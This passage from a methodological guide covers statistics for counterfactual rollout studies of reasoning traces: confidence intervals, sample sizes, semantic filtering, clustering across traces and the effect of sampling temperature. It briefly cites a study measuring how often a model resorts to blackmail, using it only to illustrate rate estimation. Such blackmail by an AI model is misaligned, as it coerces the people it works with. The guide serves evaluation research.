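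The Wilson interval fixes this by computing the standard error from each candidate for the true rate, instead of from the observed rate. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate p̂, its two ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval works from exact binomial probabilities, so it never covers the true rate less often than it should. The price is that it is usually wider than necessary. For 20 rollouts the three methods give:

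| Successes | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 0% to 25% |
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 27% to 73% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples), tested such intervals on simulated benchmark results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew the true accuracy at random between 0 and 1 and counted how often each interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either over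 Clopper–Pearson. Rollouts from one prefix behave like questions in this simulation, so the recommendation also applies to the success rate of a single arm.

When K rollouts produce no successes, a study can calculate an exact upper limit on the true success rate p. The chance of K failures in a row is (1 − p)^K, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/K). *REIN* (2026), which labels a question as beyond a model's ability when all K attempts fail, reports limits of 31% for 8 attempts, 17% for 16, 9% for 32 and 4.6% for 64. Eight rollouts without blackmail are therefore compatible with a model that blackmails almost a third of the time.

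An influence estimate compares two arms, so its interval should account for sampling error in both. If 95 of 100 rollouts succeed in the original arm and all 20 valid replacements succeed too, the usual formula assigns no error to the replacement arm. It gives an effect of −5 points, with an interval from −9.3 to −0.7, so the step would seem harmful. Robert Newcombe's method combines the two arms' Wilson intervals instead. It squares the distance from each rate to the relevant end of its interval, adds the two squares, and takes the square root. The resulting interval runs from −11 to +11 points, which better reflects the uncertainty left by only 20 replacement rollouts.

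Fisher's exact test also suits this kind of data. It holds the total number of successes in both arms fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as observed. In the example the p-value is 0.59, so there is no evidence of an effect. With five rollouts per arm, a result can be significant at the 5% level only if the observed rates differ by at least 80 percentage points. With three per arm, no result can be significant at that level.

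The exact test is more conservative than the bell-curve test, so it needs about 2/δ more rollouts per arm for the same power, or about 7 more for a 30-point effect and 20 more for a 10-point effect. This matters most in the bottom right corner of the sample-size table, where 21 rollouts at a base rate of 0.02 would produce fewer than 0.5 successes on average.

The tests in *evalci* that pair results item by item are not appropriate here. Pairing works when two models answer the same questions, but the tenth rollout in one arm does not correspond to the tenth in the other. Chandrahas also includes unpaired versions, which shuffle the arm labels as a permutation baseline does.

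### What the semantic filter costs

All these calculations count only the rollouts that enter the comparison. If a researcher samples 100 replacements and only 20 are valid, the replacement arm has 20 rollouts. If half of them succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 30% to 70%, compared with 40% to 60% for 100 valid replacements. With 100 rollouts in the original arm, the smallest effect the comparison can reliably detect rises from 19 percentage points to about 30.

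Adding rollouts to the original arm hardly helps. Even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error of the difference from 12.2 points to 11.2. The 20 valid replacements contribute most of the variance, so the study needs more of them.

The obvious solution is to keep sampling until enough new sentences are valid. If a share v of new sentences is valid, collecting m valid ones takes m/v draws on average. A 20-point effect requires 91 valid rollouts, which take an average of about 180 draws when half the sentences are valid, 455 when a fifth are, and 1,820 when one in twenty is.

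This takes less compute than it sounds, since a researcher can check the new sentence before letting the model continue. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 29 tokens per sentence, so rejecting 400 sentences generates about 12,000 tokens, roughly as many as six rollouts from the middle of a trace. This check saves less compute when neighbouring sentences share a batch, because a rollout that is invalid for one sentence still belongs to the original arm of the sentence before it. Extra rollouts that start only from valid replacements should stay out of that shared arm because they would make unusual continuations look too common.

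A researcher can sample until enough replacements are valid without biasing the comparison, provided that validity is judged from the new sentence alone. The valid rollouts are then independent draws, and the usual formulas apply. Stopping when the difference looks large enough makes a false alarm more likely, because checking after every batch gives it many more chances to occur. The stricter filter that Macar and colleagues used in the blackmail study is harder to apply without bias. Whether a removed idea returns depends on text that the model writes on its way to the outcome, so the rollouts that pass may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the removed sentence.

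Sampling until enough replacements are valid makes sense when the valid share is modest and the question is what would have happened if the model had said something else. It stops being worthwhile when valid replacements are very rare. If one sampled sentence in a hundred is valid, getting 91 valid replacements takes about 9,100 draws, and the resulting estimate describes the effect of something the model would hardly ever write. Setting a limit on the number of draws in advance stops the sampling in such cases.

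*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* includes a version of this rule for software agents. In one experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues resampled an alternative action up to three times until it passed a syntax check, and skipped the step if none passed. A limit of three was enough because only 12% of their unfiltered alternatives were immediately invalid. With a semantic filter that passes a fifth of draws, all three would fail about half the time.

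A study should report the steps it skips, along with their valid shares. Calculations have too few valid replacements more often than plans do, so a study that drops these steps without reporting them compares ordinary plans with an unusual set of calculations, those where the model had a real alternative.

### What a convergence test shows

To choose the number of rollouts, some researchers run a large number, check how much the result changes with fewer, and settle on the smallest number at which the result seems stable.

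*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 rollouts to score a proposed solution to a research-level mathematics problem. In each rollout, a language model reads the problem and the proposed solution, then attempts a closely related question whose answer is known. The score is the model's success rate. The method, called Consequence-Based Utility, assumes that a correct solution helps the model more than a wrong one.

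To find out whether 64 rollouts were necessary, Son and colleagues drew random subsets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 from each pool of 64. They repeated this 200 times and averaged the absolute difference between a subset's score and the full pool's score. With 8 or more rollouts, the average error stayed below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all four models they tested. They concluded that a small number of rollouts captures most of the signal.

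This test understates the error, because each subset is part of the pool that serves as the truth. Let σ² be the variance of a single rollout, n the size of the subset and N the size of the pool. The subset's rate has variance σ²/n and the pool's rate has variance σ²/N. Since they share n rollouts, they also have a covariance of σ²/N. The variance of the difference between them is therefore

σ²/n + σ²/N − 2σ²/N = σ²(1/n − 1/N)

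The true error has variance σ²/n, so the typical error the test measures is too small by a factor of √(1 − n/N). With 8 of 64 rollouts, it is 6% too small, which hardly matters. With 32 of 64, it is 29% too small, and with all 64 it is zero, even though 64 rollouts at a true rate of 0.5 have a standard error of 6 percentage points. Dividing the measured error by √(1 − n/N) corrects this, as does comparing subsets that share no rollouts.

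The average error over all items understates the error for items with true rates near 0.5. At a true rate of 0.5, the average absolute error with 8 rollouts is 13.7 points. Even if a score combines two related questions with 8 rollouts each, the average error is almost 10 points. The overall average can be below 5 points only if many of the scores are close to 0 or 1, where nearly all rollouts agree and an estimate from 8 is almost always right. For a single item at 0.5, reducing the average error to 5 points takes about 64 rollouts, which is the whole pool.

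Eight rollouts may well be adequate for Son and colleagues, who rank solutions and measure the quality of the ranking over many problems, so errors on single solutions largely average out. But in an influence study, the steps of interest are often those where the outcome is undecided. If the outcome has a probability of 0.5 in both arms, 8 rollouts per arm give a standard error of 25 percentage points on the estimated difference.

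In one robotics benchmark, the overall score is fairly stable with few rollouts, but estimates for single task variants are not. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) describes 50 rollouts on each of 54 task variants and 10,000 random subsamples of each size. With six rollouts per variant, the overall score averaged 34.6, and 95% of subsamples fell between 30.7 and 38.5. Correcting for the finite pool of 50 rollouts per variant widens this range slightly, to about 4.2 points on either side. For a single variant that the robot completes a third of the time, an estimate from six rollouts has a standard error of 19 points. The overall score is more stable only because it averages over 324 rollouts.

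Convergence curves are also easy to overinterpret. Sampling variance falls in proportion to 1/n, so any such curve drops steeply at first and then seems to level off, and where it appears to bend depends largely on the scale of the axes. For example, *DISA* (2026) uses subsets of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts from pools of 32 to choose a sample size for a quantity used in training, and chooses 8 because the variance and bias have flattened by then. The sample-size formula is a better guide for a success rate, while convergence tests are more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as a smoothed KL divergence.

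### One trace or many

So far the target has been one step in one trace, but many studies are meant to support broader claims, for instance that planning sentences matter more than calculations. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats rollouts from the same starting point as independent once that point is fixed, but also warns that in practice they are correlated, which limits the benefit of running more of them. These statements can both be true, because fresh rollouts are independent when the claim is about one prefix, but they all share the peculiarities of the prefix the researcher happened to choose, which matters when the claim is about prefixes in general.

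Suppose a researcher studies one planning sentence in each of J traces, with n rollouts per arm. The true effect differs from trace to trace, with a variance of τ² (tau squared). Each estimate adds sampling error with a variance of s²/n, where s² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), or about 0.5 when both rates are near one half. The sampling error is independent of which traces the researcher drew, so the variances add up to τ² + s²/n for one trace. Averaging J independent traces divides this by J:

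Var(mean effect) = τ²/J + s²/(Jn)

More rollouts reduce only the second term. The two terms are equal when n = s²/τ², and well beyond that point further rollouts achieve very little. If effects vary between traces with a standard deviation of 10 points, the terms are equal at 50 rollouts per arm. At 20 points they are equal at about 12, and at 5 points at 200. For 20 traces, the standard error of the mean effect is:

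| Rollouts per arm, per trace | τ = 5 points | τ = 10 points | τ = 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9 points | 16.0 points | 16.4 points |
| 10 | 5.1 points | 5.5 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Unlimited | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 4.5 points |

In the last column, going from 100 to 1,000 rollouts reduces the standard error by 0.2 points, while going from 20 to 80 traces would halve it.

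Miller derives the same kind of formula for benchmarks, with questions in place of traces. In one of his examples, which uses 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 13 points when each model answers each question once. With ten answers per question, it falls to 7.5 points. By the same formula, an unlimited number of answers would only reduce it to 6.6 points.

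The formula also gives the number of traces a study needs. To detect a mean effect of 5 points with 80% power when τ is 10 points, a study needs 48 traces with 100 rollouts per arm, 189 with 10 rollouts per arm, or 1,602 with one. Even if the effect in every trace were known exactly, the study would need 32 traces.

The formula requires a value for τ², which the researcher can estimate from a pilot. The variance of the estimated effects across traces includes both real differences and sampling error, so the researcher subtracts the average squared standard error to estimate τ². For example, if estimates from 100 rollouts per arm have a standard deviation of 12 points across traces and an average squared standard error of 0.005, τ² is about 0.0144 − 0.005 = 0.0094, and τ is just under 10 points. A pilot with few traces gives only a rough estimate, which can even be negative. A negative estimate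 suggests the real differences are too small to distinguish from noise.

### The résumé study in Thought Branches

In the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues ran 100 rollouts per sentence on a few traces. For hiring decisions, they used 16,000 traces and ran one rollout from the start of every sentence. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, read a short job description for a mid-level IT position and one résumé, then decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Macar and colleagues chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, with an average of 46% yes. Each résumé appeared under four names, stereotypically Black or White and female or male, and they generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name.

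A single rollout gives almost no information about the effect of a single sentence. The estimated effect is the outcome of one rollout after the sentence minus the outcome of one rollout before it, so it can only be −1, 0 or +1. Macar and colleagues therefore grouped the sentences of each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words, and averaged the effects within each cluster. They used no semantic filter, so the experiment lost no rollouts to invalid replacements. The effect is relative to what the model would otherwise have written, including paraphrases of the same sentence.

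Most of the strongest clusters for each résumé shift the chance of a yes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the largest shift is 7.5 points. Detecting a 4-point effect in a single trace would take about 2,450 rollouts per arm, so the design with many traces is much better suited to finding effects this small.

The tables of results have no standard errors, but the design allows a rough estimate. With 2,000 traces per résumé, the standard error is about 1.6 points if a cluster's sentence appears once in every trace and the decision is still open at that point. If the sentence appears in a quarter of the traces, the standard error is 3.2 points. The effects in the tables suggest a similar level of noise. It's hard to see why a sentence like "Okay, let's see." would matter, but the cluster it represents has effects of −1.6, −1.2 and +2.0 points for three different résumés.

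By that standard, many of the smaller effects could be chance. But sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" have some of the most positive effects for all eight résumés, from 1.2 to 7.5 points. That agreement across résumés is better evidence of a real effect than any single estimate. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences lead the model to apply a lower standard by pointing out that the decision is only about an interview.

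The evidence is less consistent for the claim that describing a candidate as overqualified strongly encourages a no. Several sentences about seniority have negative effects, but the cluster "So maybe he's overqualified" has a small positive effect for all four résumés where it appears in the tables. Perhaps the model was already likely to answer no by the time it wrote the sentence, and the word "maybe" left a yes possible. But the effects are only 1.0 to 1.3 points, so noise is at least as likely an explanation.

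The two designs support different claims. With 100 rollouts per sentence, a researcher can conclude that a particular sentence probably changed the course of a particular trace, if the effect is large. This is useful for investigating a single incident, but 20 traces from ten problems provide little evidence about sentences of the same type elsewhere. The résumé design supports claims about the average effect of a kind of sentence on a model's decisions, for those résumés and that prompt, but it cannot identify which sentence decided an individual application.

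The averages can also hide effects that cancel out across traces. With only one rollout on each side of a sentence, this real variation cannot be separated from sampling noise, because both produce a mixture of −1, 0 and +1. Estimating τ² requires at least two rollouts on each side.

### Why intervals must resample whole traces or tasks

A study with 20 traces and 100 rollouts per arm in each has 2,000 rollouts per arm. If the researcher treats them all as independent, the standard error of the mean effect is √(0.5/2,000), or 1.6 points. This calculation omits the term τ²/J, where J is the number of traces, and adding rollouts per trace does not reduce that term. With it included, the standard error is 2.7 points when τ is 10 points, and 4.7 points, three times the original estimate, when τ is 20 points.

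Errors this large also occur in practice. Miller compared naive and clustered standard errors on benchmarks with groups of related questions. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

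The cluster bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval that accounts for this variation. From J traces, the researcher draws J at random with replacement, keeping all of each trace's sentences and rollouts. The researcher recomputes the result, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Keeping traces whole also preserves the links between neighbouring sentences that share a batch of rollouts, without having to model them. Chandrahas includes a function for the cluster bootstrap in *evalci*.

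When several traces come from the same task, the researcher should resample whole tasks. The two traces that Bogdan and colleagues took from each problem share whatever is unusual about it, so their general claims are based on ten independent units, not 20. Similarly, in the résumé study, Macar and colleagues report that sentences more common for Black women than for White men tended to push the model towards yes, with a correlation of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.004. Those two figures together correspond to about 128 independent data points, but the clusters come from only eight résumés. Resampling whole résumés would show how much the correlation depends on one or two of them.

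Which units to resample depends on the claim. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) evaluates methods for picking one of 64 answers to each problem. Its main interval holds the problems fixed and covers only the randomness of picking an answer. To assess whether an advantage would carry over to new problems, the paper adds a bootstrap over problems. An influence study can likewise report an interval for "these ten problems" that reflects only sampling error, as long as it labels the interval that way and doesn't generalise to other problems.

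Bowyer and colleagues found that with little data, even the clustered version of the usual confidence interval missed the true value too often. The bootstrap interval for a mean is also too narrow, by about 18% with ten problems. A better option for a simple mean is to compute one average effect per problem and use a t interval, which multiplies the standard error by 2.26 for ten problems instead of 1.96. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model with separate levels for groups and questions, which takes more work but also handles measures that are not simple averages.

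## How sampling temperature changes the effect and its noise

The sample-size formulas use the success rate in each arm as an input, and that rate depends on how randomly the model picks its tokens. Two researchers who study the same step with different sampling settings are therefore measuring different effects and may need very different numbers of rollouts.

### Temperature and top-p

Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. If z_v is the logit of token v and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing v is

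p_v = exp(z_v/T) / Σ_w exp(z_w/T)

Temperature 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the highest-scoring tokens more strongly, and higher ones spread the probability more evenly. Temperature 0 would mean dividing the logits by zero, so software instead always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

If a model samples between two tokens at temperature T and the first token's logit is higher by g, it picks the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)). A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1, 0.97 at 0.6 and 0.999 at 0.3.

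Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning traces, describes samplers that apply temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, and gives Qwen3's recommended values for reasoning as temperature 0.6, k = 20 and p = 0.95.

When the sampler applies temperature before top-p, lowering the temperature can remove an unlikely token entirely. At temperature 1, the leading token in the example has a probability of 0.88, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps both tokens. At 0.6, the leading token's probability rises to 0.97, so the same top-p discards the other token. This happens at any temperature below about 0.68. A study that reports its temperature but not its top-p therefore omits a setting that can make an unlikely alternative impossible to sample.

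### Temperature as part of the quantity being estimated

The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so changing the temperature changes the distribution that the rollouts come from. An arm's success rate is an average over that distribution, and the effect is the difference between two such averages:

effect(T) = p₁(T) − p₂(T)

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about training. If the temperature is not 1, the average over rollouts is taken over a different distribution from the model's own.

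A researcher could in principle convert results from one temperature to another by weighting each rollout by the ratio of its probabilities at the two temperatures, but the weights soon become too uneven as rollouts get longer. For a single choice with a logit gap of 2, converting from temperature 1 to 0.6 reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 1.07. Over 100 such choices, it falls by a factor of about 750, so 100 rollouts are equivalent to less than one rollout sampled directly at 0.6.

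Low-temperature rollouts do not necessarily show the model's most likely behaviour. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening each token's distribution is different from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model starts with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. A has only one possible continuation, while B has three equally likely ones. The most likely complete text starts with A, because it has a probability of 40% and each text starting with B has a probability of 20%. Greedy decoding always starts with B because it picks the most likely first token.

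### Effects on variance, effect size and valid replacements

Suppose the outcome depends on one later choice between a branch that succeeds and one that fails. A step influences the outcome by changing the logit gap between the branches. The table shows two such steps, with top-p turned off. The last column covers a different case, in which the step itself is a choice between two options with a logit gap of 2, and only the less likely option counts as a valid replacement.

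| Temperature | Standard error of one arm's rate (gap of 2, 100 rollouts) | Effect of moving the gap from 1 to 2 | Effect of moving the gap from −1 to 1 | Share of valid replacements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 points | 15 points | 46 points | 12% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 points | 12 points | 68 points | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 points | 3 points | 93 points | 0.13% |

Lower temperatures reduce the noise here, but they don't always make an effect easier to detect. Detecting the first step's effect with 80% power takes 106 rollouts per arm at temperature 1, 85 at 0.6 and 247 at 0.3. The number rises at 0.3 because the effect has shrunk faster than the noise.

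At low temperature, a step that only strengthens an existing preference has almost no effect, while a step that reverses the preference looks decisive. For example, moving the gap from 1 to 4 and moving it from −0.5 to 0.5 both have an effect of about 25 points at temperature 1, but at 0.3 the effects are about 3 and 68 points. Real rollouts contain many choices, so the pattern will be less clean, but there is no reason to expect the ranking of steps to stay the same at another temperature.

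Lowering the temperature can also make valid replacements rarer, which can increase compute more than any of the effects above. Collecting 91 valid replacements would take about 760 draws at temperature 1, 2,600 at 0.6 and 72,000 at 0.3. If the two options were equally likely, half the draws would be valid at every temperature, so lowering it removes alternatives mainly where the model already had a strong preference. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, calculations already get fewer valid replacements than plans, and a lower temperature could widen this difference.

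### Choosing a temperature

The deployment temperature is the natural choice for studying a system that people use. For reasoning models, developers usually recommend 0.6 to 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), partly because lower temperatures make a model more likely to get stuck repeating itself. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose weights were compressed to two bits each. Switching from a temperature of 0.6 to greedy decoding raised the share of looping outputs from 18% to 29%, the share that hit the token limit from 13% to 26%, and the average length from 7,325 to 10,248 tokens. In an influence study on that model, greedy rollouts would be 40% longer on average and would often end without an answer.

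At a higher temperature, the model samples more alternatives, but it also continues from them differently. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured four models' success rates on code, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically with 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 1 at temperature 0 and declined, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then declined. Many easy questions peaked just above temperature 0, so the model failed them under greedy decoding but often solved them with a little randomness.

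Orly and colleagues started each sample from a whole question, not from the middle of a trace. But if the outcome rate in each arm of an influence study follows a similar curve as temperature changes, the effect is the difference between the two curves, which can grow, shrink or change sign. At a temperature of exactly 0, with no other source of randomness, each arm's rate is either 0% or 100%, so the effect can only be −100, 0 or +100 points.

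One way around this is to sample the replacement step at a higher temperature and the rest of the rollout at the deployment temperature. The result describes what would happen if the deployed model had said something it rarely says, not the average effect of its usual alternatives, so the study has to report both temperatures.

A sweep over several temperatures suits claims meant to hold more generally. It needs many rollouts, because comparing effects at two temperatures involves four arms. With 100 rollouts per arm and rates near 0.5, the change in the effect has a standard error of 10 points, so only changes of about 28 points or more are detectable with at least 80% power.

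The result of a temperature sweep also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its accuracy by 6.0 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. But without reasoning, the model solved only 7 of 78 problems at temperature 0 and 3 at temperature 1. The benefit was 45 percentage points at temperature 0 and 51 at temperature 1, each with a standard error of roughly 6 points, which is little evidence that temperature changed the benefit.

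### Pooling and missing settings

Estimates from different temperatures should stay separate, because their average is not the effect at any temperature. Suppose a researcher measures the first step in the table with 100 rollouts per arm at temperature 1 and again at 0.3. The researcher then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the less noisy one, as is usual. If the estimates match the true effects of 15 and 3 points, the average is about 4.5 points, and it would change if the researcher split the rollouts differently.

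Temperatures can also get mixed by accident. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a retry rule for answers in an invalid format. The rule starts with greedy decoding, then raises the temperature by 0.1 and lowers top-p by 0.02 after each failure, for up to ten attempts. This is a reasonable way to get a usable answer, but in an influence study, if a replacement step caused more formatting errors, its arm would be sampled at higher temperatures on average. The two arms would then differ for a reason unrelated to the step's content. It's safer to keep the temperature fixed and count malformed answers as a separate outcome.

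If a provider exposes no temperature setting, the study can only estimate the effect under the provider's default. This is often the right quantity, since users get the same default. The researcher should record the exact model version and dates, interleave the two arms in random order, and repeat a reference set of rollouts later to check for changes. The share of valid replacements among, say, 100 draws also gives readers some idea of how varied the sampling was. Without a documented setting, a null result is hard to compare with one from another model.

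A model's default sampling settings are worth checking even when users can set the temperature themselves. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey respondents, compared a small Gemini model's default run with one that explicitly set the default temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95. The results differed by at most 0.006, about as much as between two runs with the same settings. Open-weight models can come with their own sampling configuration, which the researchers switched off for their temperature tests so that no hidden top-p or top-k would apply.

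### Published sensitivity checks

The published checks mostly test whether a study's main result holds at other temperatures. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, studied how a model's uncertainty about the answer changes over a reasoning trace. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 300 grade-school math problems at temperature 0.1. After every step, Zhao sampled five short completions at temperature 0.7 and computed the entropy of their answers, which is higher when the answers are more spread out. Traces whose entropy never rose by more than a small tolerance were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the rest.

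Repeating this with completions sampled at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 gave accuracy gaps of 23.1, 16.6, 21.9 and 14.4 points. The gap is large at every temperature, and Zhao calls the result robust. But the 95% interval at 0.7 runs from 9.5 to 34.3 points, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap depends on temperature.

Zhao also varied the number of completions per step. The gap changed little, from 22.5 points with 3 completions to 21.9 with 5 and 21.2 with 10, but the share of traces that passed the entropy test fell from 84% to 74% to 70%. A stable average can therefore hide changes in how traces are classified. Three completions allow only three possible entropy values, so small rises in entropy go unnoticed. The run with ten completions also covered only 212 problems, because memory errors at long steps excluded some of the others.

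Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the point at which a model's internal state already indicates the answer with the point at which the text states it. Their main experiments on nine models used greedy decoding. As a check, they ran two model and benchmark combinations at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with 60 problems each and three samples per problem:

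| Model and benchmark | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy at 0.6 | Change in trace length | Problems with the same answer in all three samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition mathematics | 66.7% | 60.0% | +20% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, planning puzzles | 95.0% | 97.2% | −3% | 93% |

Li and colleagues report accuracy, length and consistency at a temperature of 0.6, but not the timing measure. Their check therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the pattern is not an artefact of greedy decoding.

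Changing the temperature can barely affect accuracy while changing other measures a lot. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports average multi-agent accuracy of 73.7%, 74.0% and 73.5% at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, although the absolute level of entropy depended on temperature. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares agents playing simplified poker at temperatures 0 and 0.2, with the same prompts and scoring. Most measures of the agents' beliefs hardly changed. But in the simplest game, the share of one model's behaviour classed as blind to the game's state fell from 100% at temperature 0 to 0% at 0.2. Greedy decoding can make a model act on a slight preference every time, and a little randomness may be enough to prevent this.

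Neither Zhao nor Li and colleagues measured how the influence of a step changes with temperature. The closest evidence is in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study of moments when a model changes its approach partway through a trace. The study sampled eight traces per problem at temperatures of 0, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7 from 20 training checkpoints of a small Qwen model, and used GPT-4o to label the changes of approach.

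In mathematics, traces with such a change were 18 points less accurate across all temperatures and 12 points less accurate at 0.7. In cryptic crosswords, they were 11 points more accurate across all temperatures but 5 points less accurate at 0.7. These differences are not causal effects, because a model may change its approach when its reasoning is already going wrong, and temperature affects which traces go wrong. With controls for the problem and the temperature, the crossword advantage fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

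A direct test would resample the same steps at several temperatures, with enough rollouts to compare the effects, and report the share of valid replacements at each temperature. No published study seems to have done this.

### Why temperature 0 still leaves noise

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but not the small rounding differences that depend on which other requests a server is processing. It can even amplify their effect. Suppose two tokens are nearly tied, and rounding changes the gap between their logits from +0.001 to −0.001. At temperature 1, the first token's probability falls only from 50.02% to 49.98%, but at temperature 0 it falls from 100% to 0%, and the rest of the output may change.

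Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, measured how often outcomes change between identical calls at temperature 0. Five agents each propose a solution, and another model, the integrator, reads the proposals and writes the final answer. For each of 1,000 problems, they made five pairs of integrator calls with identical input. One call was right and the other wrong in 2.1% of pairs for Gemma and 7.3% for gpt-oss. Comparing one call with a message to one call without it would show similar rates of change even if the message had no effect.

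The noise can be much larger on individual problems. On one materials-science problem, the integrator was right in 13 of 40 calls with identical input.

Some researchers measure this variation. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents in a social deduction game, ran two unchanged replays for each player and day of the game because the model could give different responses to the same prompt at temperature 0. Others take a majority vote over several calls, but this changes the quantity being estimated as well as the noise. If single calls succeed 70% of the time, a majority vote over three calls succeeds 78% of the time.

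Noise at temperature 0 is also harder to describe than ordinary sampling noise, because its distribution depends on the provider's hardware and traffic. Yang and colleagues warn that duplicate calls within one run may understate the variation between runs. If one arm runs in the morning and the other at night, a difference in their results could come from changes in hardware or traffic.

### The reproduction test in *Repair or Resample?*

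In multi-agent systems, small differences can accumulate over many calls. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, ran 200 web tasks on three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature 0. They tried to reproduce each of the 536 resulting failures three times in two ways. A full rerun restarted the task from the beginning. A replay fed the system its recorded model and tool responses up to the point of failure, then ran live. A judge model then decided whether the new run had failed in the same way and at the same place.

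| | Full rerun | Replay of the prefix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that reproduced the failure | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Failures reproduced in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

Successful runs were no more stable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

Replay helped more when it fixed more of the run. It raised the reproduction rate by 10 points when the prefix contained only two or three recorded events, which was true in 71% of cases, and by 26 points when the prefix contained nine or more. Every replayed prefix matched the recording exactly, so the remaining 19% of attempts must have differed because of something after the prefix, or because the judge was wrong.

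In one task, three replays with identical prefixes produced three different unsupported answers without any tool use in between, so only the model's output can explain the difference. Batch-dependent arithmetic is a likely cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out other changes on the provider's side.

Live tools can make a replay differ from the original run. In another task, Wikipedia's interface answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because there had been too many requests. The agents then had different information, which would have happened even with a deterministic model.

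Luan and colleagues audited 72 of the judge's decisions and confirmed five errors, all of them reproductions that the judge had labelled as different failures. After weighting, they estimate an error rate of 3.3%, or 7% if every uncertain case was also an error. If those rates apply to the replays, the judge's errors account for about 3 of the 19 points and probably no more than 7.

Luan and colleagues don't divide the rest between the model and the tools. If every failure had the same 80.78% chance of recurring in each replay, it would recur in all three replays 52.7% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. This match is puzzling because near-ties and unreliable websites should affect some runs much more than others, which would raise the observed rate above 52.7%. The full reruns do show a higher rate than expected, 41% compared with 31%.

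Tools can add variation even when no model is running. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. The database changes and test results matched in 66 runs, but only 42 of those also reproduced all the printed output. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised the number of full matches to 68. Most of the discrepancies were harmless differences in printed text, but a live agent reads that text and might react to it.

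A study can measure the three sources separately. Repeating a model call with identical input and no tools shows how much the model's output varies. Running the same request against a restored copy of the environment shows how much the tools vary. Giving the judge the same finished trace several times shows how inconsistent it is, but detecting errors it makes every time requires human labels.

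## Separating a step's effect from chance recovery

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. A researcher who replaces a step in a failed run and then sees successes needs to know how many would have happened without the replacement. This matters most for early steps, because replacing one also means resampling every step after it.

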